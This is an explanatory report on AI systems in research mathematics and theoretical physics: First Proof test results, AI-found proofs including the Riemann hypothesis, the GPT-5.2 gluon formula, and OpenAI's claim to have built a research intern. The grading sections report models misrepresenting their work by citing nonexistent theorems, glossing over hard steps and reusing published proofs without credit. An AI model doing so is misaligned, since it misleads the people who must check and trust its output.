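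Between 28 May and 1 June, the organisers tested four systems, all using publicly accessible models. Each system received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to solve them without further human input. The referees then met at Harvard, where two or three of them graded each solution without knowing which system had written it. The editors passed a solution if they judged it essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. An error in a proof counted as minor if a referee would trust a specialist to fix it without checking the correction. According to Nature, this was the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

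| System | Team | Main model | Problems passed | Cost | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | ETH Zurich, Aarhus | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 | 22.9 hours |
| Moonshot Harness | UCLA | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 | 23.1 hours |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 | 5.8 hours for nine problems |
| Momus | Princeton | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | about $1,014 | 7.8 hours |

Together, the systems passed seven of the ten problems, but no single system passed more than six. ProofCouncil submitted nothing for Problem 6 because of errors in OpenAI's API, and the organisers thought it would plausibly have passed otherwise. This is presumably why Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* credits the best system with "six or seven". Princeton's result may also be too low, since timeouts corrupted part of its run.

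The UCLA harness cost 41 times as much as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and passed the same five problems. ProofCouncil cost 27 times as much as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and also passed Problems 3 and 5. Its proof for Problem 5, about an equation for heat flow with random noise, was the most impressive of the round. It used a different approach from the human authors' proof and established a stronger intermediate result. ProofCouncil's proof cost $313, and the human authors had needed four to five weeks for theirs.

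No system made substantial progress on Problem 4, in geometry. ProofCouncil got somewhat beyond the existing literature and marked its proof as incomplete. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove. It attributed the theorem to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem, but that paper contains no such theorem.

This was an extreme case of a common fault. The referees repeatedly found that the solutions covered routine steps in great detail and glossed over the hardest ones, sometimes with a phrase like "standard arguments" or a citation to a paper that didn't contain the claimed result. In a rejected solution to Problem 5, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere, and the whole difficulty lay in that difference. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would struggle to spot the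 error. A laboratory that relied on such a system would still need an expert to read its work closely, particularly the parts stated most confidently.

The systems also failed to credit work they had evidently used. Richard Schwartz wrote Problem 2 as a variant of a question about paper Möbius bands (strips with a half twist) that he had already answered in a published paper. Three systems solved the problem by adapting that paper, and two of them reused its labels without citing it at all. Abouzaid and colleagues say that a person who submitted such a solution would have been accused of plagiarism. They also found that the systems did best on problems that resembled results already in the literature.

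How long a problem took humans was a poor predictor of whether the systems could solve it. Problem 7 had taken its authors a few hours, and all four systems solved it. Guth estimated that Problem 4 had taken about a third of his working time for two weeks, or three to four days, which is the size of task OpenAI has in mind for an intern. Problem 6 came out of four to five months of serious effort, yet ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced an essentially flawless proof for $11. Part of the explanation may be that the systems received the finished statement, whereas the problem's authors spent those months working on a larger conjecture and had to discover what they could prove.

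### A problem about winning more than the average

Problem 3, by Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov of ETH Zurich, needs the least background. Suppose someone divides a $1 prize into parts of any size, and you win each part independently with probability *p*. On average you win *p* dollars. For which values of *p* is your chance of winning at least that much always *p* or more, however the prize is divided?

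It does not hold for every *p*. If *p* is 0.4 and the prize is split into three equal parts, you need at least two of them to reach $0.40. The chance of that is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352, which is less than 0.4. Three equal parts give a counterexample for any *p* between 1/3 and 1/2, and two equal parts give one for any *p* between 1/2 and 1.

For *p* = 1/4, a short proof shows that it does hold. Suppose each part goes at random into one of four boxes. The boxes hold $1 in total, so at least one must hold $0.25 or more, and the four boxes' chances of reaching $0.25 must add up to at least 1. The boxes are all alike, so each one's chance is at least 1/4. Each box receives each part with probability 1/4, exactly as in the original game. The same argument works for 1/2, 1/3, 1/5 and so on, and other mathematicians had already published a version of it.

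ProofCouncil proved these cases and then extended the idea to pairs. For *p* = 2/7, there are seven boxes, and you keep the contents of two. However the money is divided, at least six of the 21 possible pairs contain 2/7 of a dollar or more, so your chance of getting that much is at least 6/21, or 2/7. ProofCouncil showed that this works for 2/*k* whenever *k* is 6 or more. The referees judged the mathematics correct and thought this family of cases was new.

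Milojević and Sudakov instead noticed that counting groups of boxes in this way connects the problem to the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, which is almost 40 years old, and that a known partial result on the conjecture settles the problem for every *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶. They called that observation the main novelty of their argument. ProofCouncil had also reduced the problem to an instance of the conjecture but did not identify it as one. Neither solution covers every *p* up to 1/3, the range in which mathematicians suspect the inequality always holds. UCLA's harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro attempted stronger results but relied on lemmas that were not in the papers they cited, and the referees found a counterexample to one of UCLA's lemmas.

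### October 2026: nine out of ten

The third round, in early October, used problems with human proofs of up to 12 pages. Referees now scored correctness from −1 to 1, so a wrong proof could score lower than no answer. A solution counted as correct if it scored 0.5 or above, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). Each system again had 24 hours and no human help.

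First Proof (2026) reported on 14 October that AI systems had together solved all ten problems. ProofCouncil, now built mainly on OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra, solved nine for $1,888, while GPT-6 Astra by itself solved seven for $36. MerLean, another harness around GPT-6 Astra, solved only four, so adding a harness doesn't always help. Siege, an Anthropic harness for Claude Opus 5.5, solved three and declined to submit answers to five. Humanize, which used the open-weight model Kimi K3, spent about $2,000 and solved none.

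First Proof said that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model had each solved two more problems than in June. ProofCouncil's count seems to include the problem it lost to API errors, since it had only six recorded passes. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the two rounds because both the problems and the scoring changed. Still, it is hard to attribute the whole improvement to easier problems, since a single model went from five passes for $117 to seven for $36 in four months.

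The writing improved less. Referees found the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative average scores for exposition. A correct proof that is hard to read still saves the work of finding it, but leaves much of the remaining work to whoever checks it.

### From unpublished lemmas to the Riemann hypothesis

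By October, AI was also solving problems that no human had solved. In May, OpenAI announced that its AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a long-standing conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which he had found with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On 6 October, OpenAI published solutions to hundreds of open problems.

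Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined that release in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to its model and published results on 372. It counted 63% of these as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. For 42%, it supplied a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. On average, each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. Within four days, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

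The Riemann hypothesis was proved next, on 20 November. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved it with Claude and released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all of the function's non-trivial zeros should lie on the line in the complex plane where the real part is 1/2. This limits how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from its expected value.

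Nobody could read that much code, so checking it depended on Lean. A computer can confirm that a proof follows from its assumptions, but, as SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out about an earlier OpenAI release, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question. Here, specialists had already vetted the statement, which was part of Lean's standard mathematics library. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes the remaining checks. Dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proved the library's statement, and several independently written programs checked the logic. The proof was certified within a day.

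These successes do not give a success rate. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Terence Tao reduces most claims about AI and research mathematics to one template, in which some tool, at some expense and with some human supervision, does some tasks at some rate of success. People can accept this template and still disagree on the important points because they fill in the blanks differently.

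In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They picked the problems for interest and difficulty, allowed $300 for each and gave no human help. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them and the other four models solved none. OpenAI's October release covered about 9% of the problems it had tried, or 6% counting only full solutions. A success rate of a few percent can produce many publishable results if someone tries thousands of problems, but 6% would be too low for an intern's assignments. Open problems are much harder than those assignments, though. First Proof's questions, which had been solved but not published, are closer in size, and the best system now succeeds on them nine times in ten.

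### Who chose the theorem

For each First Proof problem, a mathematician had already found the statement, believed it was worth proving and knew that a proof of at most a few pages existed. Being given such a statement therefore provides a system with a great deal of information. By Pachocki's own distinction, a well-defined task set by somebody else is an intern's task, so the tests support his September forecast much better than his 2028 one. Abouzaid and colleagues regard finding new conjectures and the right definitions as at least as important as proving things, but said in June that they had no concrete way to test this.

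*Solution of Laczkovich's Lipschitz mapping problem* (2026) contains a small, direct comparison between proving a result and finding one to prove. In early 2026, its author found a lower bound for a certain quantity without AI, and the bound was essential for arriving at the statement of one of the paper's main theorems. GPT-6 Astra later proved that theorem, contributing a lemma of its own. When the author asked it for lower bounds on the same quantity, it did not find the essential one, though it could prove that bound once it saw the statement. This is a single case, but the model, the mathematics and the user were the same for both tasks, and the model did well only at proving.

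Even with a fixed goal, a long proof requires choices about what to try next. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes Pharos, a system that runs many copies of GPT-6 Astra and records every fact they establish. Pharos found a new algebraic proof of a known geometrical criterion in just under 20 hours without human help, after GPT-6 Astra Pro had failed in an ordinary chat despite many rounds of guidance. The final proof used four of the 273 facts Pharos had established. With hints from experts at the start, Pharos found the same proof in less than 12 hours.

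That kind of search is practical in mathematics because a fact takes little effort to establish and stays true. In AI research, many of the equivalent steps would be experiments on expensive chips, with noisy results, and a laboratory could not afford to run 273 large experiments and use only four. Persistence can also be unproductive. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that when its team tried the system on 33 problems, mostly open questions from working mathematicians, it often got stuck patching one fault in a proof without getting closer to a complete solution. Pachocki had said that longer tasks depend on models recognising whether they are making progress, which the system failed to do in these cases.

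People supplied some of that judgment for the Riemann proof too. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search from a simpler mathematical setting towards one where he thought two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

In some cases, a model has also found the statement to be proved. In an earlier attempt at the Riemann hypothesis, Claude failed to prove it but found a different result about the zeta function, which nobody had asked for. It then offered to write up the result and recommended that a number theorist check it, according to Anthropic. In physics, GPT-5.2 proposed a formula before anyone had proved it. In both cases, people chose the subject but did not give the model the statement.

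## The gluon formula found with GPT-5.2

GPT-5.2 proposed a physics formula that describes gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force and so hold atomic nuclei together. The formula appeared in February 2026 in a preprint by four physicists and Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president. *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) showed that a quantity physicists usually took to be zero can be nonzero in a special case, and gave a short formula for part of that case. GPT-5.2 Pro guessed the formula, and an internal OpenAI model proved it. In April, Pachocki named physics among the fields where models had begun to provide insight, and several of the people involved in this result have described which parts the models did.

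### Why physicists expected zero

To predict how particles will scatter off one another, physicists calculate a scattering amplitude for each possible outcome. The amplitude is a complex number, and the square of its magnitude gives the outcome's probability. Physicists usually calculate it from Feynman diagrams, each of which shows one way the particles can interact and stands for one term in the calculation. A tree-level amplitude is a first approximation that includes only the diagrams with no closed loops. Krys explains in *On theoretical physics, AI and human creativity* that predictions for experiments at the Large Hadron Collider also require diagrams with one, two or even three loops. Krys wrote a doctorate on this kind of calculation.

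A gluon's spin points either along its direction of travel (positive helicity) or against it (negative helicity), and the amplitude depends strongly on the mix of helicities. In 1986, Parke and Taylor found that when exactly two gluons are negative and the rest positive, a huge sum of tree diagrams reduces to a single fraction. With only one negative gluon, textbook arguments gave an amplitude of zero. Physicists believed the same about gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. *n-point amplitudes with a single negative-helicity graviton* (2015), for example, assumes that these "single-minus" amplitudes vanish at tree level.

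The usual argument depends on counting. Each gluon has a polarisation vector, which describes how its field oscillates. Every term in the amplitude multiplies each of these vectors by another polarisation vector or by a momentum to produce a plain number. Physicists can choose a reference direction for writing the polarisation vectors. If they choose the one that belongs to the negative gluon, the product of any two polarisation vectors is zero, so a term can be nonzero only if each of the *n* polarisation vectors is multiplied by a momentum. But a tree diagram with *n* gluons supplies at most *n* − 2 momenta. With four gluons, there are at most two momenta for four polarisation vectors, so two of those vectors must be multiplied together, which makes the whole term zero.

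### The half-collinear regime

That choice of reference direction isn't always possible. The formula for a positive gluon's polarisation vector divides by a number that measures how far the gluon is from lining up with the reference direction. If a positive gluon lines up with the negative one, the formula divides by zero and the argument fails. The amplitude might still be zero, but someone has to calculate it.

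The four components of a massless particle's momentum factor into two pairs of numbers, λ and λ̃ (lambda and lambda-tilde). In ordinary spacetime, each pair determines the other, so gluons with proportional λ travel along the same line. In Klein space, a mathematical spacetime with two dimensions of time and two of space, the pairs are independent. In the half-collinear regime, the λ of all the gluons are proportional, but their λ̃ don't have to be.

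The textbook answer therefore still holds for real collisions. Even in Klein space, the amplitude is zero except at exact alignment, where it is an infinitely narrow spike. *N=4 single-minus superamplitudes and dual superconformal symmetry* (Brandhuber, Pichini and colleagues, 2026) explains where the spike comes from. Each internal line of a diagram contributes a factor 1/(*s* + *iε*), where *s* is the square of the momentum flowing along the line and *ε* is a tiny positive number. As *ε* shrinks to zero, this factor becomes an ordinary 1/*s* plus a spike at *s* = 0. Physicists normally ignore the spike because the ordinary part is much more noticeable. In single-minus amplitudes, the ordinary parts cancel, leaving only the spikes.

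Brandhuber and colleagues say that these amplitudes do not themselves contribute to cross sections, the quantities that experiments measure. They point out that three-gluon amplitudes are just as unphysical, yet physicists use them to build all the others. Guevara and colleagues were thinking of a puzzle in a simplified theory called self-dual Yang–Mills. The theory's tree amplitudes should encode the rich set of solutions to its classical equations, but nearly all of those amplitudes were thought to be zero. The new amplitudes may contain the missing information.

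### From 32 terms to four brackets

The physicists derived a general procedure for calculating the amplitudes and worked out the cases of three, four, five and six gluons by hand. The answers had one, two, eight and 32 terms.

Every term is a product of signs. In the half-collinear regime, each gluon's λ̃ is a pair of real numbers, which one can draw as an arrow in a plane, and conservation of momentum means that the arrows add up to zero. Write *s*(1, 2) for +1 if the shorter turn from arrow 1 to arrow 2 is clockwise, and −1 if it is anticlockwise. For four gluons in a fixed order, the hand calculation gave

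*A* = ½ [*s*(2, 3) *s*(4, 1) + *s*(1, 2) *s*(3, 4)].

Here *A* is the "stripped" amplitude, which leaves out the factors that enforce alignment and conservation of momentum.

GPT-5.2 Pro found much shorter versions for a region in which arrow 1, the negative gluon's, lies on one side of some straight line through the origin and all the other arrows lie on the other side. Physically, this describes one gluon decaying into the rest. For six gluons, 32 products of four signs each became a product of four brackets with two signs in each. From the four short cases, the model guessed a formula for any number of gluons *n*:

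*A* = (1/2^(*n* − 2)) × the product, for *m* = 2 to *n* − 1, of [*s*(*m*, *m* + 1) + *s*(1, 2…*m*)].

The second sign in each bracket compares arrow 1 with the sum of arrows 2 to *m*. For four gluons, this is

*A* = ¼ [*s*(2, 3) + *s*(1, 2)] × [*s*(3, 4) + *s*(1, 2…3)].

Suppose the arrows are (−3, −6), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 5), which add up to zero. The turns from arrow 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 to 4 are all anticlockwise, and so is the turn from arrow 1 to the sum of arrows 2 and 3, which is (2, 1). Each bracket is −2, so *A* = ¼ × (−2) × (−2) = 1. If gluons 3 and 4 swap arrows, the second bracket becomes +2 and *A* becomes −1. When the two signs in any bracket differ, the bracket is zero and so is the amplitude. The longer hand-calculated expression gives the same values, but the short formula makes it much easier to see that 1, −1 and 0 are the only possible ones.

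### The proof and the checks

The team then gave the problem to an internal version of GPT-5.2 running in a harness. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) reports that the model reasoned for roughly 12 hours, arrived at the same formula and produced a formal proof. According to Latent Space's *Doing Vibe Physics*, a podcast page giving Lupsasca's account, this was a fresh session whose prompt included what the team had already learned. The model may therefore have had a lot of help finding the formula, but it still had to find the proof.

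The proof starts from the physicists' procedure, an adaptation of the Berends–Giele recursion, which builds amplitudes for many particles from those for fewer. The procedure cuts the ordered list of gluons into consecutive blocks in every possible way and adds up the results. In the decay region, nearly all of these contributions are zero. A block of two or more gluons contributes only if two differences have opposite signs at every cut inside it: the difference between the average directions on the two sides of the cut, and the difference between the directions of the two gluons next to it. In a block of two gluons, these differences are the same, so they can't have opposite signs. For longer blocks, the model multiplied the two differences at each cut and added up the products with suitable weights. The total is a variance, which cannot be negative, so the signs must agree at some cut.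 This leaves only the term with every gluon in its own block, which can be rearranged into the formula.

The physicists checked by hand that the formula solves the recursion. They also tested it against several rules that any such amplitude must obey. One is Weinberg's soft theorem, which fixes what happens as a gluon's energy falls to zero. When that gluon is the last one, the amplitude should become the one for *n* − 1 gluons times a known factor, which equals the formula's last bracket divided by two. In the Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026), the group says it spent a week breaking down the solution, checking it and turning it into a paper.

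### Who found what

According to Latent Space, the physicists had worked on the problem for over a year. Andrew Strominger of Harvard told the Gazette that when they tried ChatGPT on it in spring 2025, "it just fumbled". His former student Alex Lupsasca joined OpenAI that October, after a newer model had reproduced one of his black-hole results in half an hour or less. The model had failed at first, and succeeded only after he gave it an easier textbook problem as a warm-up. He then began asking colleagues for problems they were stuck on. Strominger picked one that the group had failed to solve but that was easy to state clearly, and Lupsasca expected the model to get it wrong.

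Latent Space credits ChatGPT with finding the half-collinear regime. This is unlikely given the preprint's account, in which the failure of the textbook argument comes before the cases that the physicists worked out by hand. A footnote on the podcast page describes the regime as one particle decaying into the others, but that is the narrower region where the formula holds. Krys credits GPT-5.2 Pro with helping to identify that region, but OpenAI did not release the conversation, so it's hard to know how much prompting this took.

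Part of the idea was older still. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026), like the preprint, credits both Edward Witten and Roiban, Spradlin and Volovich with the insight that single-minus amplitudes exist at a special point. It describes the model's contribution as pattern recognition, which is useful but different from knowing where to look. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but its description seems fair to the conjecture. It is less fair to the proof, which required a new argument.

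To test whether a model could have spotted the loophole, Krys asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with web search off, whether the textbook argument had any exceptions. The model never considered unusual arrangements of momenta, but it found the flaw once Krys gave it a hint. The physicists had to suspect, without such a hint, that a result in several textbooks might have an exception.

### From gluons to gravitons

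On 4 March, the same team published a second preprint, *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026), which extended the result to gravity, where the signs become absolute values and the particles no longer have a fixed order. For five gravitons, the full expression has 44 terms, which reduce to a product of three factors in a special region. According to OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026), the team gave GPT-5.2 Pro the gluon paper and asked it to construct the gravitational version, and the model solved the problem and drafted the new paper.

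This time OpenAI (2026) published a 110-page transcript. Krys, who went through it, was surprised by how little the physicists steered the model. Many of their prompts were just "go ahead" or "yes please do that", but others gave direction. OpenAI praises the model for its surprising use of the directed matrix-tree theorem, which replaces a sum over all the ways of joining points into a tree with a single determinant. In one prompt, the physicists told the model to "use the matrix tree thm". In another, they asked it to look for a simpler region and suggested putting the particles in a particular order. They may have been taking up the model's own suggestions, but the list of prompts alone doesn't show who had the idea.

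The transcript also may not show the first attempt, because it dates from 17 February, four days after OpenAI announced that the extension to gravitons was done. Still, the whole project was fast. Krys estimates that without AI it would have taken at least several weeks, and possibly months.

### How physicists received it

Lupsasca called the gluon formula "the first significant discovery in theoretical physics that is done by an AI". Strominger was less sure that the group had needed the AI, saying they might have found a clever trick the next day, or never. OpenAI's announcement included comments from two other physicists. Nathaniel Craig of UC Santa Barbara called the preprint "clearly journal-level research" and was already thinking about what it meant for his own group's work. Nima Arkani-Hamed, who had been curious about these processes for about fifteen years, said that finding simple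 formulas had always been fiddly. He had long thought computers might automate it, and he considered this example especially well suited to AI. He works at the same institute as Guevara, and the preprint thanks him for discussions.

OpenAI said in February that it was submitting the gluon preprint for publication. Other physicists soon built on it. Serrani and Skvortsov (2026), in *Amplitudes in self-dual (higher-spin) theories*, recalculated the four-gluon case by a different method, got the same answer and extended the result to a family of related theories. They called the original finding a "powerful observation". They mainly used the physicists' discovery that the amplitudes exist, not the models' formula for the decay region. By August, a reference work had included the exception. Miller (2026), in *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory*, still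 lists single-minus tree amplitudes as zero but gives the new result in a footnote. Miller was also writing a paper with Guevara.

Brandhuber and colleagues, at Queen Mary University of London, extended the amplitudes to a highly symmetrical relative of the gluon theory and proved that one of its hidden symmetries survives for any number of particles. The signs in the original preprint depended on a convenient choice of coordinates, so the physicists first had to rewrite them to remove that dependence. Claude Opus 4.6 helped with most of the calculations, and the physicists confirmed them all. This work may be better evidence of how AI can help with everyday research than OpenAI's own project, because it was done at a university with a commercial model.

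### Beside an intern's assignment

Simplifying the hand-worked cases was an intern's task. The physicists supplied the expressions and knew what they wanted, and anyone could test a shorter version by putting in numbers. Guessing the general formula went beyond that, because nobody knew that a short one existed. The proof was also a well-defined assignment, but much harder than the word "intern" suggests. Krys, who has a doctorate in the subject, put the chance of finding the proof without strong help at below 5%.

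The request to extend the gluon paper to gravity resembles the September description even more closely, because it had a clear goal and a worked example to follow. It was also much more than a few days' work, if Krys's estimate is right. No model chose the problem in either project. OpenAI said, when writing about another GPT-5.2 result, that such systems "are not independent researchers".

Neither project shows how often this works. Lupsasca was collecting problems that had stumped his colleagues, and a success was far more likely than a failure to become a preprint. Both successes also took a lot of expert time. The internal model took 12 hours to produce its proof, and the physicists took a week to check it and write it up. GPT-5.2 Pro produced its 110 pages on gravitons in about a day, and checking and writing took most of the next two weeks.

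## OpenAI's September 2026 announcement that the intern goal was met

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern, which it had promised for that month. The announcement takes up two sentences of *Research acceleration*, a long post mostly about how heavily OpenAI's researchers use coding agents. OpenAI said it had met the goal according to its own measurements, but it didn't say which measurement was decisive or what result would have counted as a failure.

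### Whether the bar moved

OpenAI's September definition covers "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

The phrase "well-defined research tasks" is close to Pachocki's April example of a particular technical idea that a system could carry out. It also fits a March article in MIT Technology Review, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026), which described a system that would take on "a small number of specific research problems". In October 2025, Pachocki had not said what kind of task interns would handle.

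"Under human direction" is no weaker than the October goal, because Pachocki used "autonomously" only for the 2028 system when he described that goal. It does seem weaker than the description in March, when Heaven called the planned system "an autonomous AI research intern" that would solve those problems by itself.

Direction can mean a paragraph of instructions at the start of the week or a correction every twenty minutes. The September definition leaves out Pachocki's April measure of how long a system can work alone. That omission favors OpenAI's claim, because more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that take a person four to eight hours had involved at least one intervention.

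The measure of a few days dates from March, when Pachocki, as quoted by Hvylya, spoke of tasks that would take "a person" that long. In September, OpenAI made the standard harder by replacing "a person" with a "skilled researcher", but easier by adding the word "including", which means that only some tasks need to take a few days. A system that mostly did two-hour jobs and occasionally finished a three-day one would fit the September wording, but probably not the March one.

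The definition omits October's promise that interns would "meaningfully accelerate" OpenAI's researchers. Later in the post, OpenAI says its findings are consistent with the impression "many of us have internally" that agents are meaningfully accelerating research. The company therefore relies on staff opinion, supported by usage data, to address its original test. The post also values the agents' work in dollars, which makes it hard to tell whether OpenAI runs them at close to the scale Altman described in his October recap.

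In September, OpenAI applied a slightly looser standard than the one it had described in the spring. It kept the same kind of task but relaxed the length requirement. It also left out the effect on researchers, which was the hardest part to prove and arguably the reason for wanting an intern.

In July, Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researcher Says GPT-5.6 is Better at AI Research* that Noam Brown, a researcher at the company, considered GPT-5.6 better at AI research than most human interns. By that standard, OpenAI would have met its goal two months early. But a model could outperform most human interns and still fail at the three-day tasks in the September definition.

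### Who uses the agents, and how much

OpenAI calculated daily spending by pricing each person's use of the models at the API rates outside customers pay. It then ranked people by how much they used agents. In mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth. Mink, in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*, points out that these prices don't show what OpenAI actually pays to run the models. They still put cheap and expensive models on one scale, but the total can rise when researchers switch to a more expensive model, even if they give it no more work.

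This may have happened in the summer. In the post's chart, as Willison (2026) describes it, the median researcher's daily use rose from close to zero in February to about $150 in June, stayed near that level into July, then climbed steeply to roughly $600 by late August. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI tools, guesses that the steep climb was when staff got access to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI announced on 3 September. In the same weeks, research teams were rebuilding their workflows after OpenAI paused some training, which may also have created work for agents.

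Heavy users spend far more than typical ones. In a laboratory of 100 researchers whose spending matched OpenAI's figures, the top ten would each spend at least $7,000 a day, or at least $70,000 together. That is more than twice the total for the bottom fifty, who would each spend at most about $600 a day, or about $30,000 together.

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, attributes this to a few people being comfortable with many agents while most use them more hesitantly. Another possible explanation, based on the post's methods appendix, is that OpenAI counts anyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure, manage projects or provide other support. A project manager may have little use for a coding agent, while an infrastructure engineer might run ten at once. The broad definition makes it hard to know how much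 a scientist who designs experiments typically spends.

OpenAI calculated the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays by comparing the total running time of all agents in the research organisation with human working time. The agents' total was lower than the humans' until June, but 3.1 times as high by mid-August. The true figure was probably a little higher, because OpenAI's records cover most but not all agent use. The ratio is for the whole organisation, and if running time is spread as unevenly as spending, the median researcher had far fewer than 3.1 agent-workdays each day.

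OpenAI also found that a rising share of people ran four or more agents at once. It used each person's daily peak, which may last only a few minutes, and included subagents, the extra agents that an agent starts to handle parts of its own task. A researcher who makes one request can reach four if the agent divides the work among three subagents. The measure shows that people are learning to run work in parallel, but not that they supervise four projects all day.

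### More experiments and fewer requests for help

The number of experiments per active experimenter was higher in August than in any month since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. This number is a closer measure of research than running time, because an experiment at least produces a result. It rose along with Codex use, but OpenAI noted that its available computing power had also grown significantly since 2025. A researcher with twice as many GPUs can run twice as many experiments of the same size without help from an agent. Separating the two causes would require knowing how much computing power each experimenter had and how large the experiments were.

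The figures on technical help may be better evidence that the agents are useful, though they look less impressive. OpenAI found that researchers were posting fewer new threads each day in one of the main internal channels where they ask other teams for support. As far as OpenAI knew, the questions had not moved to another channel staffed by people. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments also saw attendance fall. Kahn wrote that several teams had stopped holding these sessions, but according to OpenAI only one had stopped entirely.

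People generally stop asking colleagues for help when they can get good enough answers more easily elsewhere. An agent could run all night without helping anyone, but questions would soon return to the support channel if its advice didn't work. Some of the questions may have moved to private messages, which a count of public threads would miss. Still, the decline in threads is consistent with OpenAI's breakdown of what agents do, in which technical help and experiment monitoring grew noticeably between January and August while high-level planning remained a minimal share of the agents' output.

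### Why 3.1 agent-workdays is not three days of research

Kahn's article for Fortune opened by reporting that OpenAI's agents produced "more than three days of research output" for every day its human researchers worked. It later quoted OpenAI's own wording, "3.1 agent-workdays of effort". That wording contributed to the confusion, since "effort" and "workday" are both words for human labour. *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) converts the figure to a combined 24.8 hours of agent running time for each eight-hour human day.

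Suppose a researcher starts four agents. One writes a piece of code in three hours. Another monitors a training run for eight hours and finds nothing wrong. The other two spend 6.9 hours each trying different fixes for the same bug, and the researcher keeps only one fix. The total is 3 + 8 + 6.9 + 6.9 = 24.8 hours, or 3.1 agent-workdays.

A skilled person might have needed eight hours to write the code, four to fix the bug, and perhaps half an hour in total to check on the training run. That comes to 12.5 hours, or about 1.6 workdays. If the researcher spends two hours giving instructions and checking the results, the net saving is 10.5 hours. That is more than a day's work but less than three days of research, and the idea behind the work could still turn out to be wrong.

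With other tasks, the same running time could replace more than three days of human work. An agent may take ten minutes to read a thousand log files that would take a person a week. If a faster model let the four agents do the same work in half the time, the total would fall to 1.55 agent-workdays, even though the researcher would get the results sooner.

The gap between these measures appeared again in the autumn. OpenAI published a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, on 18 November. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the median researcher's daily use had reached $2,400 in October, and running time averaged 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher. More than two thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users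 used up to $23,000 worth a day.

Emberson's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, calculated the growth rate from spending data. The two OpenAI figures are consistent with monthly doubling, since they rose fourfold, from $600 to $2,400, in about two months. But running time less than doubled over the same period. Researchers may have moved to models that cost more per hour, or ordinary users may have started to catch up with heavy users, which would raise the median much more than the total. Spending and running time would therefore give very different estimates of how much more research OpenAI was doing.

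The November follow-up also included a survey that comes closer to measuring value. The median respondent, out of 101, said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If they meant that six people with agents could do the work of ten without, each person would be working about 1.67 times as fast (10 ÷ 6), which is a large gain but much smaller than 3.1 or 5.7. These answers are only opinions about a hypothetical trade, and other staff complained in interviews about "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgment.

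### OpenAI as its own examiner

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) makes the main objection to the announcement, which is that OpenAI chose and defined the goal, made the measurements and then judged its own success. Gear Live thinks the figures are probably accurate but objects that nobody outside the company can check them.

Some of this is hard to avoid. A company has to set its own research goals, and OpenAI made failure much more embarrassing by announcing this one almost a year ahead. Only OpenAI has the records of what its agents do. The definition is the weak point, because OpenAI settled on the final wording when it already knew what its agents could do. If it had published sample tasks and a required success rate in October 2025, most of the objection would disappear, even if OpenAI still graded the results itself.

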